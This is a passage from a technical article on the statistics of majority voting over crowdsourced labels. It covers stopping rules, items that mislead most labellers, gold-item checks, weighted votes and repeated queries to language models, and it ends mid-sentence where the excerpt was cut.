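For the same reason, the answer is very sensitive to p. If a requester believes that p is 0.7 and buys 17 labels, but p is really 0.65, accuracy is 90% instead of 96%, and reaching 95% would take 29 labels. Measuring p on 100 gold items leaves a standard error of almost five percentage points, so a mistake of this size is quite likely. (At exactly p = 0.7, even 15 labels would come within two thousandths of a percentage point of the 95% target.)

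Whether 95% accuracy is worth paying for depends on what a wrong label costs. Two more labels are worth buying if the gain in accuracy multiplied by the cost of a wrong label exceeds the price of the two labels. At p = 0.7, going from one label to three is worthwhile if a wrong label costs at least 24 times as much as one label. Going from three to five is worthwhile if it costs at least 38 times as much, and going from nine to 11 if it costs at least 97 times as much. A team labelling evidence for a medical decision might well buy 11 labels per item. For a training set, the cost of one wrong label is hard to state because it depends on how the program learns from it.

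Getting every item in a dataset right takes many more labels. With p = 0.8, seven labels per item give 96.7% accuracy, or about 33 wrong labels among 1,000 items. By the exact sum, a 95% chance that all 1,000 are right requires 35 labels per item, and each further tenfold increase in the number of items adds about ten more. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, prove that the number of labels needed per item grows with the logarithm of the number of items, and conclude that it is unwise to label a whole dataset this way. They propose taking large votes on a small set of items, using the results as gold items to find the best labellers, and having those labellers label everything else once.

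### Stopping as soon as the vote is decided

Buying a fixed number of labels wastes money whenever the result is settled before the last vote. If two of three labellers have already agreed, the third can't change the outcome. A requester can therefore ask two people first and pay for a third label only if they disagree. The result is always the same as that of a three-label majority, and so is the accuracy. Two labellers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average cost is

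2 + 2p(1 − p) labels per item.

This comes to 2.42 labels at p = 0.7, 2.32 at p = 0.8 and 2.18 at p = 0.9. It never exceeds 2.5, the value when labellers guess.

Lin and colleagues use the general form of this rule in all their experiments, asking up to k labellers but stopping once one label has more than k/2 votes. At p = 0.7, a five-label majority then needs 3.9 labels on average and a seven-label majority needs 5.4. The savings are larger for better labellers. At p = 0.9, a five-label majority needs only 3.3 labels on average.

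The rule takes longer, because the requester must wait for the first answers before asking for more. It also records less about each item, since a third label could have turned a 2–0 result into 3–0 or 2–1, which deserve different degrees of trust.

### Stopping at a fixed margin

Stopping once the majority can no longer change still treats a 3–0 and a 3–2 vote as equally good. Another rule keeps collecting votes until one label leads by a chosen margin, d. With d = 2, the vote might end at 2–0, 3–1 or 4–2. *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) works out the accuracy and cost of this rule by treating it as a gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until they have won or lost a set amount. Here a correct vote moves the count up by one, a wrong vote moves it down by one, and voting stops at +d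 or −d.

Under the basic model, the margin alone determines how likely the winner is to be right, and every item now ends with the same margin. The accuracy is therefore

q = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

The average number of labels follows from a simple observation. Each vote moves the count towards the correct label by 2p − 1 on average. At the end, the count is +d with probability q and −d with probability 1 − q, which averages d(2q − 1). The average number of votes is the distance divided by the speed:

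average labels = d(2q − 1)/(2p − 1).

The table compares this rule with buying a fixed number of labels, using the smallest margin that reaches each target.

| p | 95%: fixed number | 95%: margin and average labels | 99%: fixed number | 99%: margin and average labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67 | d = 8, 37.0 | 133 | d = 12, 59.1 |
| 0.7 | 17 | d = 4, 9.3 | 31 | d = 6, 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 7 | d = 3, 4.8 | 13 | d = 4, 6.6 |
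| 0.9 | 3 | d = 2, 2.4 | 5 | d = 3, 3.7 |

At p = 0.7, the fixed margin saves about half the labels for either target, and no rule could do much better. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis note that, when p is known, stopping at a fixed margin is a case of the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

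Raising the margin of votes required to accept an answer improves accuracy much faster than it increases cost. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis give the example of labellers with p = 0.75, whose odds of being right are 3 to 1. A margin of two raises the odds to 9 to 1, a margin of three to 27 to 1 and a margin of four to 81 to 1, while the number of labels grows roughly in proportion to the margin. One labeller with p = 0.9 also has odds of 9 to 1, which the less accurate labellers need 3.2 labels on average to reach. The more accurate labeller is therefore worth up to 3.2 times the pay per label.

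The number of labels an item needs varies widely around the average. With p = 0.7 and d = 4, a quarter of the items finish after four labels, but a tenth need more than 16. The requester can't know the cost of any one item in advance, although the total for thousands of items is predictable. The requester also doesn't have to wait for votes one at a time. As Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis point out, if the current lead is two and the target is four, the requester can order two labels at once, because the vote can't end with fewer than two more.

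*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the rule can go when p is high. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose each move separately, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

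The formula shows why a margin of three was enough. Suppose the model errs once in 1,000 moves, which is about what the team measured for answers of normal length. A margin of two would then leave about one wrong move in the whole task, while with a margin of three, only about one run of the task in 1,000 would contain a wrong move. Because the model was so accurate, most moves needed just three votes, though one needed 18 rounds. The team also discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long. Without this filter, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent.

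### When the vote stays close

Collecting votes until one label leads by a fixed margin uses the most votes on the items where they help least. If labellers are guessing (p = 0.5), reaching a margin of d takes d² votes on average, or 16 for d = 4, and the result is right only half the time. An item with p = 0.51 takes almost as many votes and ends with the right label 54% of the time.

When Mechanical Turk offered this rule as a standard option, practitioners complained that a 7–2 vote isn't as convincing as a 6–1 vote, although the margin is five in both. The two are equally reliable under the basic model, but the critics had a point, because the closer vote suggests a lower p, as with the jury that split 507–493. If an item's p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, a 6–1 majority is right 96.5% of the time, a 7–2 majority 94.5% and a 15–10 majority only 84%. Boyarskaya and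 Ipeirotis report that Mechanical Turk eventually removed the option. They propose starting with a range of plausible values for p and updating it after every vote, which gives the requester a current estimate of both accuracy and remaining cost.

A cap on the number of labels is a simpler protection. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) adds one to Wald's test, for example when a requester can afford at most ten labels per item. In simulations for *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya, 2024), labelling stopped when the estimated probability of the leading label passed a threshold, or after five labels. With labellers between 80% and 100% accurate, this rule had about the same error as a five-label majority (0.83% against 0.86%) and used a reported 2.75 labels per item. The saving may be a little smaller, since the paper also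 reports labelling 4,517 items with a budget of 15,000 labels, or about 3.3 each. With labellers between 60% and 90% accurate, more items reached the cap, and the average rose to 4.07.

Part of this saving comes from giving more weight to better labellers, and the rest comes from moving labels from easy items to doubtful ones. Kumar and colleagues took the second idea further in another simulation, with 15,000 labels for 5,000 items. They gave every item one label, then gave each remaining label to the item that was most uncertain at the time. With the more accurate labellers, the final error was 0.29%. A plain three-label majority with labellers of 90% average accuracy would have an error of 2.8%.

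For some items, the best decision may be to give no label. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that answer the same question many times and report the most frequent answer. Its rule can stop early, use the whole budget, or decline to answer if the leading answers are too close to separate within the budget. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rule drew 22.3% fewer answers from a small model than a fixed eight per question, but declined 18.8% of the questions. On MATH, a harder set, 82.5% of the answers it gave were right, but it declined half of the difficult questions that the model could not solve.

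Liu and colleagues also prove that, with two possible answers, the average number of votes any stopping rule needs to reliably identify the more frequent one grows at least as fast as 1/(2p − 1)². The exponential bounds give the same scaling for a fixed number of labels. Stopping early reduces the number of labels needed, but a nearly even vote still takes many to settle. These rules also don't establish whether the more frequent answer is correct. If most labellers get an item wrong, requiring a larger margin makes the wrong label more likely to win.

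## What happens when labellers are right less than half the time?

When each labeller is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 0.400 with one labeller to 0.352 with three, 0.317 with five and 0.290 with seven (first table of accuracies). This follows from a symmetry in the binomial formula.

### The mirror rule

Suppose an odd number n of labellers are each right with probability 1 − p. Each is then wrong with probability p, so their wrong votes follow the same distribution as the right votes of labellers with accuracy p. Their majority is wrong exactly when more than half the votes are wrong, and that happens with probability q(n, p). Therefore

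q(n, 1 − p) = 1 − q(n, p).

Swapping the labellers' accuracy and error rates also swaps those of the majority vote. At p = 0.6, a majority vote needs 67 labellers to be right 95% of the time, so at p = 0.4 a vote of 67 labellers is wrong 95% of the time. If five labellers with p = 0.4 all agree, they are right only 12% of the time, but a requester who believes that p is 0.6 will estimate 88%.

Condorcet's theorem therefore has a counterpart: if p is below one half, q falls towards 0 as the group grows. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) state both results in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. If p is exactly one half, the mirror rule gives q = 1 − q, so q is one half for every n, and paying for more labels does not improve accuracy.

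Sheng and colleagues call p below one half an adversarial setting, but labellers can be wrong more than half the time without being hostile, for example because they read a rating scale backwards. Reversing every label then turns an accuracy of 0.2 into 0.8. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore argue that systematic incompetence is unstable, since voters who learn of it can reverse their judgements. This argument holds only if voters find out and are usually wrong on every item, because a crowd that is wrong only on some items would spoil its good labels by reversing everything.

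### Close to one half

The vote magnifies small differences in p around one half. The slope of q at p = ½ is

n · C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n − 1), or about √(2n/π).

One labeller's vote changes the result only if the other n − 1 split evenly, and the fraction in the formula is the probability of an even split. That probability shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but any of the n labellers could cast the deciding vote, so the product grows roughly as √n. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives the exact slope, which is 1.5 for three labels, 1.9 for five and 8.0 for 101.

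With 101 labels, p = 0.51 gives q of about 0.58 and p = 0.49 gives about 0.42. A difference of two percentage points in individual accuracy becomes a difference of about 16 points in the accuracy of the majority vote. When p is this close to 0.5, a slight change in the wording of the instructions could determine whether a large crowd's majority vote is more often right or wrong.

### Items that mislead most people

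Few crowds have an average accuracy below one half. A more common problem is a crowd with a good average whose labellers are usually wrong on certain items. Suppose each labeller is right 85% of the time on nine tenths of the items and 35% of the time on the remaining tenth, which are misleading. Average accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80.

| Labels per item | Ordinary items (p = 0.85) | Misleading items (p = 0.35) | All items | If every item had p = 0.8 |
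|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.350 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.282 | 0.874 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.235 | 0.900 | 0.942 |
| 11 | 0.997 | 0.149 | 0.912 | 0.988 |
| 51 | over 0.999 | 0.014 | 0.901 | over 0.999 |

Accuracy approaches 0.90 instead of 1 because the vote ends up right on all the ordinary items and wrong on all the misleading ones. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) states the general rule that, with unlimited votes, accuracy equals the share of items with p above one half, plus half the share with p exactly one half.

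Accuracy in the table also rises above 0.90 and then falls back. As the previous section showed, each added pair of labels has roughly 4p(1 − p) times the effect of the pair before. This factor is 0.51 for the ordinary items and 0.91 for the misleading ones, so the gains on ordinary items run out first, while further labels can still tip close votes on misleading items the wrong way. The gains outweigh the losses only up to 11 labels.

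Such reversals occur in practice. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, a paper on asking language models the same question many times, shows that accuracy on a mix of easy and hard questions can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as votes are added. Liu cites its finding that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, did first better and then worse on physics questions as the number of votes grew. Liu also constructs five sets of items that all have a single-vote accuracy of 0.75. As votes are added, accuracy stays constant on one set, falls on another, dips and recovers on a third, rises and then falls on a fourth, and rises slowly on the fifth. Accuracy stays constant, for example, if every labeller is always right on three quarters of the items and always wrong on the rest.

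Misleading items do less harm when the dataset has enough moderately hard ones to offset them. By the mirror rule, majority accuracy over equal numbers of items at p = 0.35 and p = 0.65 averages exactly one half for any n. Dietrich and Spiekermann use this in a version of the jury theorem. If an accuracy of 0.5 + x is at least as common as 0.5 − x for every x > 0, larger groups do better than smaller ones, but they approach certainty only if no items are misleading. The dataset in the table doesn't meet this condition, because a tenth of its items have p = 0.35 and none have p = 0.65.

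In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of majority voting on language models that check whether another model's work meets a given requirement. They compared the models' verdicts with human ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, judged each of a sample of programming tasks nine times. On the 80% of requirements where it was usually right, a few votes brought its accuracy close to 100%. On the other 20%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five and 2.4% with seven. It was 0% with nine votes, but only because the team had used the same nine verdicts to sort the requirements into the two groups.

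The model's overall score gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements. Compared with one vote, it was 0.6 points higher with three votes and 3.6 points lower with nine. The other five models in the test scored 0.6 to 4.0 points higher with nine votes than with one, so the harm depends on the labeller as well as on the items.

People have similar blind spots. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most respondents said yes, presumably because the city is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. In pilot tests for a set of true-or-false trivia questions, only 30% correctly judged whether Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique, and only 10% whether Japan has the world's highest life expectancy. Prelec, Seung and McCoy chose the 80 trivia questions so that the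 majority had been wrong on about half of them in the pilot tests, so the set shows that such questions exist but not how common they are.

### A class that labellers miss

Sometimes the items that most labellers get wrong all belong to one class. Suppose 5% of items are positive (abusive comments, say), and labellers recognise a positive item 40% of the time and a negative one 95% of the time. One labeller is right on 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 92% of items. Taking a majority of five raises this to 96%, but lowers the share of positives found from 40% to 32%.

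Overall accuracy rises because negative items are 19 times as common as positive ones and the vote removes nearly all the false alarms. Only 30% of the items that a single labeller calls positive are truly positive, compared with 94% of those that a majority of five calls positive. Beyond five labels, the extra positives missed outweigh the extra false alarms removed, and accuracy falls towards 95%, the accuracy of labelling every item negative.

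A lower threshold fixes much of this. If two "positive" votes out of five are enough, the requester finds 66% of positives and still labels 96% of all items correctly. However, false alarms increase, and only 61% of the items labelled positive are actually positive.

Real labellers miss things more often the rarer they are. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, miss rates reach 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. If three screeners missed 95% of dangerous items independently, a majority vote would find fewer than one in a hundred. *Reducing the low-prevalence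 effect with probe trials* reviews earlier attempts to remove this tendency and notes that it is hard to do.

Majority voting can also do worse than a single labeller at judging the price of art. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of 90 modern works. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a price above $30,000, while the majority did so only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so a professional who doesn't recognise a piece sensibly guesses that it is cheap. The vote then counts this shared knowledge about prices once for each person.

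### Asking people what others will answer

Prelec and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing any correct answers. Each respondent answers the question and predicts what percentage of other people will give each answer. The requester averages the predictions and picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one given more often than predicted.

People who know an obscure fact usually know that it is obscure. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles. It is west. Suppose 30% of people know this and expect only 15% of others to agree with them, while the 70% who are wrong expect 90% to agree with them. The average prediction for "west" is then 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%. Since 30% actually say "west", it is more popular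 than predicted, and the method selects it.

The proof uses two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it isn't. Suppose 90% of people would say "yes, it is the capital" in the first world and 60% would in the second. Respondents know these figures but are unsure which world they live in, so they predict a "yes" share between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share is 60%, lower than predicted, and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. In general, an answer gets more votes in the world where it is correct than in the other, so the correct answer gets more votes than people predict on average. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence ratings alone can't always identify the correct answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. On the Philadelphia question, those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident.

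Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals and 14% fewer on trivia. For artworks, it in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high price" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

A lower threshold also lets a wrong minority answer win more often, which matters most when few people vote. Suppose that respondents predict on average that 25% will say "no" to the Philadelphia question. With five respondents, "no" then wins if at least two choose it. If "no" is correct and 40% say so, this happens 66% of the time, compared with 32% for a majority vote. If "yes" is correct and only 10% say "no", the method is wrong 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a majority vote. The guarantee holds for a very large group of ideal reasoners.

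The method can only use knowledge that some respondents have. Rutchick and colleagues used it to predict the winners of American football games, and it was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a plain majority. Among the fifth of participants who did best on a football quiz, it was slightly more accurate than the majority, at 60.2% compared with 59.0%. With knowledgeable basketball fans, it was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the majority. These differences amount to a few games each, so the evidence for forecasting is weak. The trivia result was also modest, and respondents in that test mostly predicted splits close to even, which gives the method little information to use.

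*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the method did worse than a majority vote when combining the answers of language models, and proposed an inverted version of it. With human labellers, the method at least doubles the number of questions each person must answer. It makes most sense for a small number of important items on which some labellers are likely to have special knowledge.

### Why agreement cannot reveal the problem

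Requesters often check quality by measuring how often labellers agree. Two independent labellers with the same accuracy agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

A = p² + (1 − p)².

The agreement rate A stays the same if p and 1 − p are swapped, so A = 0.68 fits p = 0.8 and p = 0.2 equally well. Solving for p gives p = ½ ± ½√(2A − 1), and A alone does not determine which sign is correct.

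Collecting more labels doesn't reveal whether labellers are right more or less than half the time. Three labellers with p = 0.8 are unanimous 52% of the time, and so are three with p = 0.2. Even the full record of "yes" and "no" votes is ambiguous. A dataset in which 7.6% of comments are toxic and labellers are right 80% of the time produces, on average, exactly the same pattern of votes as one in which 92.4% are toxic and labellers are right 20% of the time. Requesters can usually rule out the second reading because they already know, without looking at the votes, that most comments are harmless.

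Common sense is less useful when only some items are misleading. In the dataset with a tenth of misleading items, two labellers agree 72.5% of the time, whereas they would agree only 68% if every item had p = 0.8. Applying the formula to 72.5% gives an estimated p of 0.835, so differences between items make the crowd look more accurate than it is. In the example with the missed class, labellers agree on 89% of items while each misses 60% of the positives. One warning sign is that when one labeller says "positive", a second agrees only 15% of the time. But this could mean that labellers miss many positives or that they raise many false alarms, and these problems need opposite remedies.

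Liu's general point is that "consistency is not correctness". This is especially true of language models, which often give the same wrong answer.

### Gold items and how many to use

Gold items settle the question, because the share of them that a labeller gets right is a direct estimate of p.

A requester needs few gold items to tell whether p is above or below one half if p is far from one half. The requester checks whether the labeller got most of them right. This is a majority vote with gold items in place of labellers, so the same binomial sum applies. For a 99% chance of the correct verdict, 13 gold items are enough if p is 0.8 or 0.2, 31 if it is 0.7 or 0.3, and 133 if it is 0.6 or 0.4. Estimating the value of p takes more items. The standard error with g gold items is √(p(1 − p)/g), so getting within five percentage points 95% of the time takes about 250 items at p = 0.8 and almost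 400 near one half.

Finding misleading items, which most labellers get wrong, requires enough distinct gold items (items whose correct labels are known), however many people answer each one. Twenty people answering the same ten gold items give 200 answers, but those answers reveal nothing about kinds of item missing from the ten. If a tenth of the dataset is misleading, a random set of 20 gold items has a 12% chance of containing no misleading item, and it takes 29 to include at least one with 95% probability.

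A random sample also contains too few items from a rare class to measure accuracy on it. If 5% of items are positive, 100 gold items include about five positives, and an accuracy of 0.4 measured on five items has a standard error of 22 points. The requester could easily conclude that labellers recognise most positives when they recognise only 40%. It is better to choose gold items by class, for example 100 positive and 100 negative, and to report the two accuracies separately.

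Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024), in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, analyse a project in which users of a phone app sorted images of skin lesions into seven types. Three quarters of the images had known answers. The app drew these equally from the seven types and mixed them with the new images, and users did not know in advance which images had known answers.

Labellers behave differently when a class is common, which is a problem for gold sets with equal numbers of each class. In the skin-lesion data, users missed the rarest types more often among the new images, where those types were scarce, than among the balanced known images. Accuracy on a balanced gold set may therefore be too optimistic. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that rarity can make people either too reluctant or too ready to call something a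 target, depending partly on whether they get feedback after each answer. A requester who wants gold items to predict accuracy on the real job should mix them unmarked into the normal work at roughly the natural rate, and withhold feedback on them if the other items have none.

Measuring accuracy by class can still miss a type of item that labellers usually get wrong. In the first section's example, half the abusive comments are plain insults that each labeller recognises 95% of the time, and half are sarcastic comments that each recognises 45% of the time. Accuracy on abusive comments, measured with gold items, would be 70%, for which the formula predicts 83.7% with five labels. The vote would actually find 70.3% of them, because its loss on the sarcastic comments nearly cancels its small gain on the insults. Measuring the two types separately would reveal this.

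The requester may not know in advance which types of item are misleading, and collecting several labels on each gold item helps to find them. Suppose 100 gold items have five labels each, and ten of the items are misleading, with p = 0.35. On average, the majority will be wrong on about ten items, of which seven or eight are misleading. Reading the items the majority got wrong may show what they have in common.

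Two labels per gold item are enough for a useful test of whether voting will help. Liu proves that a three-label majority beats a single label if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. In the dataset where a tenth of the items are misleading, the shares are 27.5% and 6.25%, so the dataset passes the test. If labellers were always right on 80% of items and always wrong on the rest, the shares would be 0% and 20%, and the requester would learn that extra labels are a waste of money. The proof applies to the true shares, which a small gold set only estimates, so some doubt remains about borderline results.

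Gold items can also be wrong. Peng and colleagues tested several professional teams on a pilot set and hired the most accurate labellers, all above 90%. A second group then labelled everything independently. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items, which by the agreement formula means an accuracy of about 95% or about 5%, and the pilot test rules out 5%. The researchers re-examined every item on which the groups disagreed, but any mistake that both groups made stayed in the final labels. They had also removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to check. This is reasonable for a test with definite answers, but accuracy on gold items probably overstates accuracy on a dataset that still contains such cases.

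### More than two labels

With more than two possible labels, the one with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them, so labellers can be wrong more often than right and still produce a good vote. If there are K options, labellers are right with probability p, and wrong answers spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong options, each wrong option gets a share (1 − p)/(K − 1) of the votes. The correct option is the most popular when p exceeds that share, which simplifies to p > 1/K.

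Suppose there are four options, p = 0.4, and errors are spread evenly, so each wrong option is chosen 20% of the time. With three labels, at least two are correct with probability 0.352. There is also a 0.288 probability that one label is correct and the other two are different wrong options, in which case a random tie-break picks the correct one a third of the time. The total is 0.352 + 0.096 = 0.448, up from 0.400 for a single label. Five labels give 0.509, and the probability tends to 1 as more are added.

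If instead all the wrong answers go to one option, the other two get no votes. Labellers pick the correct option 40% of the time and the wrong one 60% of the time, so the majority of three labels is right with probability 0.352, as in the two-label case. The result depends on whether labellers choose the correct option more often than the most common wrong one.

When a wrong option is more popular than the correct one, adding a few labels can raise accuracy even though the wrong option will win in the long run. Suppose 40% of labellers choose the correct option, 45% choose one wrong option, and 10% and 5% choose the other two. Three labels are right with probability 0.410 and five with probability 0.427, so a requester who tried both would see a steady improvement. But because the most popular option is wrong, accuracy falls to about 0.29 with 101 labels. With few labels, the correct option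 benefits from the votes that the two least popular options take from the leading one, and this advantage disappears as the number of labels grows.

The surprisingly popular method also needs adjusting, because more than one answer can get a larger share of the vote than respondents predicted. Prelec and colleagues group the predictions by each respondent's own vote and use them to reweight the vote for each answer.

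In the skin-lesion project, voting among seven classes worked well even though individual labellers were weak. On new images, the average user was right 42.7% of the time, while the most common answer, from about 24 labels per image, was right 78.2% of the time. Part of the gap arose because heavy users were more accurate, which raised the share of correct labels to 58.1%. Hasan and colleagues also found that some errors were much more common than others. On the known images, users mistook ordinary moles for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, 13.8% of the time, but for actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch, only 3.9% of the time. They recognised actinic keratosis 48.3% of the time, well above the one seventh expected from guessing, but the vote will find such patches reliably only if no single wrong label attracts more votes. A requester with several possible labels can check this by using the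 gold items of each class to compare the share of correct answers with the share of the most common mistake.

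## What changes when some labellers are better than others?

Suppose labellers differ in accuracy but still make errors independently. A requester then has to ask whether a majority vote is still more accurate than the best labeller alone, and whether every vote should count equally.

### The vote against the best labeller

Sheng and colleagues consider three labellers with accuracies p − d, p and p + d. Adding up the four patterns in which at least two of them are right gives

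q = 3p² − 2p³ + (2p − 1)d².

The first two terms are the formula for three equal labellers. The last term is positive when p exceeds one half, so unequal accuracies make the vote slightly more accurate. At p = 0.7, a spread of d = 0.1 raises q from 0.784 to 0.788. But it also raises the best labeller's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8, which is higher than the vote's.

When three labellers have accuracies of p − d, p and p + d and err independently, their majority vote is more accurate than the best labeller only if d is small enough. At p = 0.7, the vote's accuracy is 0.784 + 0.4d² and the best labeller's is 0.7 + d, so the two are equal at a break-even d of about 0.087. Labellers with accuracies of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 are within that limit, and their vote is right 78.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the best of them. The break-even d is about 0.048 at p = 0.6 and 0.102 at p = 0.8.

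The same result follows from the labellers' odds of being right. The vote differs from the strongest labeller's answer only when the other two both disagree with it. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, report that a vote of three is better than the strongest labeller alone when the product of the two weaker labellers' odds exceeds the strongest labeller's odds. At the break-even point above, the accuracies of 0.613, 0.7 and 0.787 give odds of 1.58, 2.33 and 3.70, and the product of the first two equals the third.

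The same test applies to adding people to an existing group. If everyone in the group has p = 0.7, two more labellers with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.65 still improve the vote, although they lower the average accuracy. This is true for any odd group size, because two newcomers can overturn only a one-vote lead. Two equally accurate newcomers improve a group at p = 0.7 if each is right more than about 60% of the time, and a group at p = 0.9 if each is right more than 75% of the time.

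Relying on the best labeller also requires finding out who it is, usually with gold items, and that person must have time to label everything. A requester who doesn't know which labellers are more accurate can only pick one at random, who will be right with probability p on average. The vote of three is more accurate than that whenever p exceeds one half.

### What a good average guarantees

Owen and colleagues generalise Condorcet's theorem to labellers with any mixture of accuracies. If the labellers err independently and their average accuracy stays above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. If the average stays below one half, it approaches 0.

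The theorem guarantees nothing for a small group. Three labellers with accuracies of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, but their majority is right only when at least one of the two weaker labellers is right, which happens with probability 1 − 0.72² ≈ 0.48. Conversely, labellers with accuracies of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 average only 0.48, but their majority is right 52% of the time.

When the labellers' average accuracy is exactly one half, the majority's accuracy can be anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61, even in a huge group. The low figure arises if just under half the labellers are always right and the rest are almost always wrong. The majority is then right only if at least one of the poor labellers is right, and the probability of that approaches 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 0.39, as the group grows.

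Owen and colleagues work out which mixtures of accuracy are best and worst for a given average. With three labellers averaging more than 0.625, or five averaging more than about 0.577, the majority is least accurate when everyone is equally accurate. The binomial formula therefore gives a lower limit on the majority's accuracy for unequal labellers with the same average. The formula is exact if each label comes from a person drawn at random from a large pool, because each vote is then right with the pool's average probability.

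### Giving better labellers more weight

A requester who knows each labeller's accuracy can do better than count votes. By the earlier argument for majority voting, if the two labels are equally common, a "yes" from a labeller with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides the odds by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each labeller has a weight of

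w = log(p/(1 − p)),

and the most probable label is the one with the larger total weight. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), by Nitzan and Paroush, is an early publication of this rule. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that it is the same as naive Bayes, a standard method in machine learning. If one label is more common than the other, the requester adds the logarithm of its prior odds to its total.

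| Accuracy p | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (natural logarithm) | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

Suppose a labeller with p = 0.9 calls a comment abusive and two labellers with p = 0.7 call it harmless. The first labeller's weight is 2.20 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.69, so the label should be abusive. The odds that the comment is abusive are 9 / (2.33 × 2.33) = 1.65, a probability of 62%. If the other two had p = 0.8, their combined weight would be 2.77 and the label should be harmless.

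Weak labellers can still be useful when they don't decide most items. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) describes a group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Its best member is right 90% of the time and a simple majority only 87.7%, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In that vote, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when the strong two disagree. Many other sets of weights produce the same decisions in this group, so rough estimates of accuracy would work just as well.

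A labeller with p below one half has negative log-odds, so a "yes" from someone who is right 20% of the time gives the same evidence as a "no" from someone who is right 80% of the time. If the 20% labeller joins two labellers with p = 0.7, a simple majority is right 57% of the time. Ignoring the newcomer and tossing a coin for ties raises this to 70%, and reversing the newcomer's answers raises it to 83%. Gao and colleagues prove that, in large crowds, labellers with accuracies p and 1 − p are equally valuable to the best possible method.

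The rule assumes the accuracies are known. A labeller who answers all of ten gold items correctly has an estimated p of 1 and an infinite weight, and so could overrule any number of others. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which gives an estimate of 11/12 and a weight of 2.4. Estimates near one half also need care, since a labeller who seems to be right 45% of the time may really be right 55% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich show that when accuracies are estimated from data, there is no longer a single best rule in the usual (frequentist) statistical framework.

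### Estimating accuracy without gold items

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) describes how to estimate error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. Their example was patient records, in which any entry may be wrong. Their method is now the standard one for weighting crowd labels.

The previous section showed that the agreement rate of two equally accurate labellers fits both p and 1 − p. With three labellers, we can use the agreement rates to tell who is better. If their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the two labels are equally common, the three pairs agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of items. Only one set of accuracies above one half produces those three rates.

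The method finds the accuracies by alternating between two calculations:

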